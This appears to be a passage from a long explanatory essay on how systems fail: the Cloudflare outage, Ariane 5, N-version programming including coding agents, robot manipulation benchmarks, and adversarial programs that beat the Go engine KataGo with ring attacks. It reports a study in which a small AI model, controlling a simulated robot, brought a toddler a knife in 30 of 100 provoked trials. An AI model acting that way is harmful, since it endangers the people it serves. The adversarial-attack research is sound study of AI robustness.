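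At the time of the outage, Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to the new one. The old version kept running when it received the oversized file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked visitors by score turned away many real people, while those that did not use the scores were unaffected. In this rough comparison, the old version did less damage by producing wrong scores than the new version did by halting. That might not have been true if the wrong scores had let attackers in, and people can take longer to notice wrong scores than a halted network.

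At 13:05, before they had found the cause, engineers reduced the damage by switching two internal services back to the old version. The old software served as a backup with a different design, although nobody had kept it for that purpose. Cloudflare's listed remedies included checking its own configuration files as strictly as user input.

### Ariane 5, 4 June 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after launch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to a number that was too large for its field.

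Two identical units on the rocket measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup with the same software. Engineers had taken most of that software from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on earlier Ariane rockets this let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it.

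The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so about 37 seconds into the flight the value exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an exception.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on it. A simulation on the ground would have exposed the problem.

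The routine's results were no longer needed, so the overflow did not have to destroy the rocket. But the specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, and the force of the air tore it apart.

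Shutting down makes sense if a component has broken, because the other unit is probably still sound. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the programme's engineers had thought almost entirely about such random hardware failures and had treated software as correct until shown to be at fault. Their shutdown rule therefore switched off two healthy units because both contained the same design error. Restarting them in flight was not feasible, because a restarted unit could not easily work out the rocket's orientation. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

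### Why different backups still fail together

One remedy is to have a different team write the backup's software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the system runs all the versions at once, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. Avižienis helped invent this form of design diversity. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together on one input in a million.

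*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks fifteen mainly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The experimenters accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

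Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions failed independently, with failure rates p1 to p27, the chance that none fails on a given input would be P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p27). One can calculate P1, the chance that exactly one fails, in a similar way. Over a million inputs, two or more versions should then fail together about 1,000,000 × (1 − P0 − P1) times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at 127. The experimenters counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once.

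Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson think that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also miss common misconceptions more often than random slips.

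Defenders of N-version programming, mainly Avižienis and his former students, objected that the experimenters had used student programmers, a casual development process and too few acceptance tests. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions went into use. They cited their own experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

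In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had lower failure rates than those in the critics' earlier experiments. They also said that counting identical faults misses the point, because the voter compares outputs and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs for the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, which used a process close to the one the critics favoured, also found that the versions did not fail independently. On the narrow question of independence, Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument.

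However, their figures also show that majority voting helped. A single version failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three with voting failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one, by a rough calculation from the individual failure rates. Les Hatton, a software researcher, later defended multi-version systems on the grounds that voting removed most failures, even though it fell far short of what the theory predicted.

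AI has made extra versions easy to produce, which has revived the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same mistake. The specification required a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

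Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the method, but one very bad version inflated the average for single versions. Its 10,469 failures were more than half of their total, and voting easily overrules it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs each on average. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but mostly left the common one, since two versions that share a mistake outvote a third that is correct.

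Changing the programming language did little to make the failures independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped more than changing the language or the wording of the request, but the failures were still far from independent.

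Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that backups fail independently at the low failure rates life-critical software requires. A target of one failure in a billion hours corresponds to more than 100,000 years of running time. Different backups are still better than identical ones, but multiplying their failure rates together does not give a trustworthy combined rate, because the calculation assumes independence.

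### When stopping is the right response

Mark Joseph, one of the defenders, objected to how the 1986 experiment defined failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that the voter would detect the disagreement and would not pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that if producing no result were acceptable, any program could be made perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

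Whether that answer holds depends on what happens after the program stops. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped safely. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs controlling the flaps and slats disconnected the system, and the crew could land safely with backup procedures. In both cases, it was enough to know that something was wrong. Ariane 5, however, had no safe way to stop using its orientation data in mid-flight.

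Stopping is often safer for stored data too, because a program that continues after an error can overwrite or lose information for good. In the 2014 study, ignored errors caused 12 catastrophic failures and needless shutdowns caused four, but those numbers are small and don't include the shutdowns that prevented damage. Stopping one server can also limit the harm to others. Aspirator found a bug in HBase where, if a server failed to release its lock on a table, the program logged the problem and continued, which could leave every server that used the table waiting forever. The developers changed the handler so that it cleaned up and shut down only the faulty server.

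Some designs make stopping and restarting the normal response to errors. Engineers at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, which have to keep working when individual calls fail. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, so one can crash without corrupting the others. Programmers let a failing process stop rather than try to write a repair for every possible error. A separate supervisor process then starts a replacement in a known state. If the replacements keep crashing, the supervisor stops as well, and a supervisor above it restarts a larger part of the program.

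George Candea and Armando Fox of Stanford University took the idea further in 2003 with crash-only software. Such a program stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery code. Any data that must survive a crash has to be stored outside the part that crashes. Most error handlers are untrustworthy because they rarely run, but this recovery code runs every time the program starts, so its defects come to light much as those of other code do.

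Restarting works best when the cause was temporary, such as a lost message or an unlucky order of events. It doesn't fix a cause that persists. A restarted Cloudflare program would have loaded the same oversized file and halted again, unless something had first restored the old file. A failure also does less damage when the part that stops is small. A payroll program that handled each employee in a separate process would lose only the process for the employee with the missing start date, and would still pay the other 3,999. The supervisor would still have to report the missing salary to someone, because silently dropping a bad record is another way of ignoring an error.

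## Why robots struggle to handle objects

A crashed program can often restart from saved data, but a robot cannot undo dropping a plate. Trying again helps only if nothing has broken. A person can put a wet dinner plate in a dish rack in about two seconds, yet this task involves most of what makes handling objects hard for a robot.

### The physics of a wet plate

A finger exerts no force on the plate until they touch. The force then climbs steeply, because neither ceramic nor a metal finger gives much. Suppose the hand and arm act like a stiff spring, so that each extra millimetre of movement after contact adds 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. If the robot misjudges the position of the rim by a millimetre, it either squeezes 20 newtons too hard or fails to grip the plate, depending on the direction of the error. The same error hardly matters while the hand is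 moving through the air. Contacts also begin and end throughout the task, as the fingers close on the rim, the plate knocks against a wire and settles into its slot, and the fingers let go.

When a robot holds a plate between two fingers, friction has to support the plate's weight. Each finger can supply a friction force of at most μN, where N is the squeezing force and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the surfaces grip. The fingers can hold a weight W if 2μN ≥ W. A 600-gram plate weighs about 6 newtons. If the plate is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with 6 newtons, but if washing-up liquid lowers μ to 0.1, each must press with 30 newtons. A camera cannot measure μ and gives only a rough idea of the weight. The robot can't safely squeeze everything hard, because the force needed to hold a soapy plate would crush a paper cup.

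If the grip on a plate fails completely, the plate falls about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Friction is usually weaker once surfaces are sliding, so stopping a slip takes more force than preventing one. People begin to tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second, before they are aware of the slip. A robot policy that issues 20 commands a second can issue only two in that time, and it can respond to the slip only if its sensors register the movement. A camera may well miss it, because the hand hides the part of the plate it is holding.

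Tests in simulation suggest that robots do much worse when their view is blocked or they respond late. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) subjected seven robot policies to 22 kinds of disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, reducing the policies' success rate to about a third of normal. Delaying the commands to the arm cut success by more than half. Losing some commands did less harm than delaying them, probably because a late command fits a situation that has already passed.

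Engineers can design the hand to compensate for some of the errors. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes soft hands that bend to fit an object, so the controller has to make fewer corrections. However, it is harder to calculate where a soft finger is and how it is touching the object. Grippers with two parallel jaws remain very common because their contacts are repeatable and easy to control, although they can do little to turn an object they are holding.

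### What touch adds

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, reviews what they do in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Some adapt quickly to pressure and others slowly. One type, the Meissner corpuscle, detects the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

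Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden, filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. He then filmed her again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She could see as well as before and still had feeling in the rest of her hand, but she failed several times to pick up a match from the box and couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table. Once she had hold of a match, she fumbled to turn it the right way round. In all, she took about four times as long to light one as she had before.

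She still succeeded, though slowly, by using her eyes and the rest of her hand to make up for the missing sense, which is a good example of graceful degradation. The film is limited as evidence about robots because it shows only one person, who had learned the skill with touch and then lost that sense without warning. Someone who had practised for years with numb fingers might do better, and a robot trained without touch is closer to that case.

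Brooks's main argument is that video of people doing chores lacks the information robots most need, which is information about touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training humanoid robots on such video, hoping to repeat the success of machine learning with speech, images and text. Brooks points out that in all three cases engineers had first put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech recognisers, for instance, receive sound that other software has already cut into short frames and split into frequency bands. The methods for doing this came from the telephone industry, and existed because people had spent a century recording and transmitting sound. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks also suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a robot policy usually learns to map the current sensor readings directly to an action.

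The comparison with speech and images suggests, but doesn't prove, that touch needs the same treatment. Brooks's example from vision is a network structure, modelled on animal brains, that detects a pattern wherever it appears in an image. Many newer image models learn well without most of that structure. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investment, as he more or less acknowledges. It is too early to check his forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

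### The case for more data

Companies that train robots on large sets of examples reply that robots can do a great deal without touch. A visitor to Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, told Scientific American that the company's robots have no force sensing. The visitor had expected robots to need it to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but more demonstrations had been enough. For each task, an operator steers the robot through the motions hundreds of times, and the company trains a model on the recordings.

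Unlike film of human hands, recordings like these include the commands the robot received and the positions its joints reached. If a gripper is commanded to close fully but stops at four millimetres, the difference shows that something is in the way. The recordings also include the operator's corrections. The key and peanut butter examples are therefore evidence against the claim that such tasks require fingertip sensing, but they are weak evidence that robots can learn dexterity by watching people.

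In 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs that took 10 to 15 minutes. Later that year the company let a successor, π\*0.6, learn from its own practice. The robot attempted a task, people stepped in to correct some of its mistakes, and a second network estimated whether each action had made success more likely. Training then favoured the actions that had. According to the company, this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. Practice exposes a robot to the awkward positions its own mistakes lead to, which demonstrations rarely include because skilled operators rarely get into them.

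The company also attempted a set of "robot Olympics" chores, which Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed as things any eight-year-old can do and a humanoid should be able to do. The company says the robots in its videos work without human help, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

A robot's reliability is hard to judge from a video, however. Figure filmed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without human intervention, but The Decoder notes that the company gave no error rates. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and any error ended the run, the robot would complete all 61 in 54% of attempts. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Figure's newer hardware partly addresses Brooks's criticism. The Decoder's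 *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes cameras in the palms, for when the hand blocks the head camera's view, and fingertip sensors that register forces as small as three grams. Durability may be the harder problem. According to Newman, some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but none of these sensors stand up to heavy use.

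Progress on robot benchmarks has sped up sharply. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five of them. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every policy built specifically for robots. But most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the robots are slow.

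Nobody knows how much this approach will improve with more data. Bai and colleagues note that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law, the steady relation between data and performance that developers of language models depend on. Data from real robots is expensive because someone has to run the robots. Simulation is much cheaper, and in March 2026 Ai2, an American research institute, announced robot-control policies that it had trained entirely in simulation and that worked on real robots without further training.

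### Language models in control of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test from November, shows the contrast between walking and handling especially clearly. The language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details.

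Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Astra's 61 successes were spread very unevenly across tasks. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at walking, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. It succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts at playing a chess move, shelving a box, racking a dish, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants, and it never succeeded at laundry. The conveyor task required an exact fit, so handling in itself was not the obstacle. But a dish lying on a table has a low rim that fingers can't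 easily get under, and clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them.

The poor results with dishes may be because the models plan badly, or because picking up a plate with three stiff fingers is very hard, whoever is in control. Having a person steer the same simulated robot would help to separate these explanations. The test also can't show how the robot would manage a real wet plate, because simulators simplify contact. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated benchmark that includes placing a dish in a rack, but does not capture uncertain friction, parts that give under pressure, force feedback or the jerky alternation between sticking and slipping. These cause much of the difficulty with a wet plate, so success in such a simulation would be weaker evidence of real-world ability than it seems. Still, when Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on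 a real arm, the simulation predicted success rates only roughly but was better at predicting how much each change to the scene would lower them.

Language models are also slow. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports another simulated test, this one of four leading models, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (2026). On the instruction tasks, Astra made an average of 17 planning decisions in 32 minutes, or about one every two minutes. At that speed a model cannot respond to a slip, so a faster controller has to. All four models did better than specialised policies at following instructions and at spatial reasoning, but worse than a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the instruction mentioned the handles. When the testers removed the record of past actions, Astra failed to put a block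 into a box in two of four layouts. Both times it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

An AI model that responds well to a situation described in text may still fail when it has to act through a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often misread the scene. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home.

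### Small changes to familiar tasks

Robot policies can also fail at tasks they have learned well when something incidental changes. Much of the evidence comes from variations on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for an arm with a two-jaw gripper, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best policies complete more than 95% of the original tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the noise in the images. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for four of the ten policies tested.

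| Policy | No change | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |

Moving the camera or the arm's starting position lowered success rates the most, with several policies falling from about 95% to below 30%. Some changes were small, such as tilting the camera by 2 degrees, but others that Fei and colleagues also call modest moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. A person whose view shifted that much would also reach for the wrong place at first. People who put on prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, correct their aim within a few dozen attempts. The policies in these tests could not adjust this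 way because their training had ended.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal when the main camera was moved. OpenVLA-OFT completed 60% of the tasks, while a version without the wrist camera completed 17%. The wrist camera is a modest example of degeneracy, because it has a different view from the main camera and is also useful in normal work.

The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it usually still reached for the soup. The policy had learned to match movements to scenes, and the words had little effect. The robustness score of Rabanser and colleagues would not reveal this because it is a ratio of success rates.

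More varied training data reduces the drop. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, which raised its overall score on the changed tasks from 68% to 80%. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a new starting position.

Newer policies do better still. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites overall scores on LIBERO-Plus of 86% for π0.5 and 84% for VLANeXt. In the paper's own tests on one group of ten tasks, π0.5 completed 85% from a new starting position, compared with 21% for OpenVLA-OFT. VLANeXt's designers tried many versions and kept the ones that did best on LIBERO-Plus, so its high score is weaker evidence that it can handle changes nobody thought of.

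Higham and colleagues also found that moving the camera changed the successful runs. π0.5 took 22% longer to complete them, and its gripper opened and closed 38% more. In one run it dropped a bowl, picked it up again and finished the task. The extra movement is a drawback, but a policy that can recover from dropping a bowl is less brittle than one that never drops anything in normal conditions but can't recover when it does.

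In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but altered the robot's equipment in eleven ways, at five levels of severity. They moved cameras, miscalibrated the camera relative to the arm, ran the controller at the wrong speed and wore down the gripper's pads. Average success for eight policies fell from 93% to 91% at the mildest level, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the most severe. The decline was mostly gradual, but individual policies can fail much more abruptly. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, strong motion blur cut π0.5's success rate to less than 1% of its normal level. Worn or oversized pads did relatively little harm, lowering π0.5's success from 97% to an average of 89%.

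Training on more varied images doesn't necessarily help a robot handle calibration errors. If the arm's direction is off by 10 degrees, a command to move straight ahead sends the hand slightly to one side, but the camera image looks normal until the arm moves. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus variations performed better than the original with moved cameras, but no better with this fault. One policy, X-VLA, was almost unaffected by it. Most policies output a small movement at each step, so their errors can accumulate, whereas X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach. Cui and colleagues suggest that this lets the arm keep correcting its course. But X-VLA was among the worst policies when the camera was moved, completing about 30% of tasks.

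The studies disagree about how much false reports of the hand's position matter. Cui and colleagues found that they made no difference, apparently because the policies located the arm by sight. Chen and colleagues found that they were among the most damaging errors. Both groups tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, so the disagreement probably comes from how, or how strongly, they applied the errors.

Robots cope less well with several changes at once than with one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested twelve policies in *VLA-GAUGE* and found that the average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of change to 2.9 with three. They then trained π0.5 on the kinds of situation in which it had failed. In scenarios excluded from training, its robustness to one combination of changes rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points after training on data that varied one thing at a time. Its score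 on unfamiliar tasks rose by 72.4 points. The right training data can therefore remove much of the brittleness in these benchmarks, provided somebody has identified the weakness first.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, making them efficient and largely unconscious. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so people do it with effort and not especially well, which makes it easier for a machine to match.

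In some recent results, language models followed instructions and reasoned about space better than specialised policies did, but were worse at opening doors. The models that could work out a sum for an abacus could not load a washing machine.

The order in which robots have mastered physical skills fits Moravec's account badly. Animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before any made tools, so on his account walking should be harder to reproduce than handling objects. Yet simulated humanoids walk reliably but fail at handling dishes, and some legged robots can relearn to walk after damage. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. It adds that no robot can yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

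The physics of the tasks explains this order better than their evolutionary age does. A running robot has to control only its own body, whose properties its engineers know, on hard ground that stays the same for the whole race. A simulator can represent both quite accurately, so engineers can train a policy there for as long as necessary. A laundry robot has to handle cloth, which is difficult to simulate, and garments that hide one another and differ from load to load.

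How easy a task feels to people is still a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine, so the observation has held up better than the evolutionary explanation for it. Even if that explanation is correct, it would not be enough to predict how long the gap will last. Natural selection took many generations to refine movement, whereas Figure trained its dishwasher robot in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once.

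## Go programs beaten by a simple strategy

In 2022, researchers beat the strongest public Go program with a strategy that loses to amateurs. Go programs have played better than any human for nearly a decade. The game has none of the physical difficulty of handling a wet plate. Both players see the whole board, every move has an exact result, and a computer can simulate as many games as its owner can pay for.

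In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest Go program available for download, learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, the program follows promising sequences of moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is called a visit. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the results of the search and its estimates match how the games ended. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle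 repeats. By 2022, training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

### Training an opponent for one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to the network and see the output, but could not inspect the network's internal values. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

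The adversary's first trick relied on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, territory with enemy stones in it does not count. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary.

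The new adversary exploits a real weakness. It places stones that KataGo tries to surround, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

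The adversary is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it, KataGo beats those amateurs, and it beats KataGo, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on a public server against a KataGo-based program unconnected with the researchers. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost certainly beat any human or machine. Other players have since used the method against several other top programs. But a computer had to find the weakness first. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it.

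### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information at a point only with information from its immediate neighbours. To judge whether a long group is safe, the network has to pass a count of liberties from stone to stone over dozens of layers. The counts from each direction add up correctly if the group has ends, but in a ring they can keep going round and include the same liberties again.

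Suppose a ring with five liberties is in a race with an enemy group that has eight. The ring will lose because the opponent needs fewer moves to fill the ring's liberties. If the program counts around the ring twice, it gets ten liberties and evaluates the ring as winning, so it plays elsewhere.

Wu supported this by showing that the misjudgement went away when he edited positions to break the ring but leave the inner stones surrounded. He was over 70% confident in the general account. A correct method would need to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, adds that such a ring often survives anyway, so the wrong count usually does no harm. He had noticed a couple of years earlier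 that other programs misjudged rings, but nobody had yet built an opponent that made rings form.

### Three attempted repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

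Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They expected Go to be an easy case. The programs play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Because the game is a contest, learning to resist attacks need not conflict with learning to play well. The ring attack and the way to avoid it are also simple enough to explain to a beginner.

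KataGo's developers had by then raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a per cent. A new adversary still beat it with a larger, oblong ring. Another used a quite different method, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as though it could then capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and here that rule blocks the recapture. The network's input includes the forbidden moves, but the rule hardly ever affects who wins, so ordinary games give the network little training in recognising when it matters.

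For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained to beat the updated KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had already played. The ninth adversary still won by using a ring around a very small inner group. People can barely tell these variations apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one did not reliably help KataGo against the next.

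For the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players. It also lost to ring attacks. Even the original adversary, which was trained against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
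|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Special starting positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

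The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. The ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers. But the gift attack still took only 6% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat, and the ninth adversary took 26%.

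The transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. Tseng and colleagues see self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore certain positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a later paper from 2025, suggests that self-play is not essential either. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained networks to imitate a million games between strong human players. In positions from 24 recorded games by the original adversary, their convolutional network was vulnerable to the attack 70% of the time. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the main cause is probably a lack of examples in both kinds of training games.

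### Where matters stand in 2026

Ju and colleagues also trained a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the figure from 70% to 24%. This network reads the whole board better, but the result is weak evidence of a working defence, because the attack was a fixed set of old games and every defence described above did well against attacks it had already faced.

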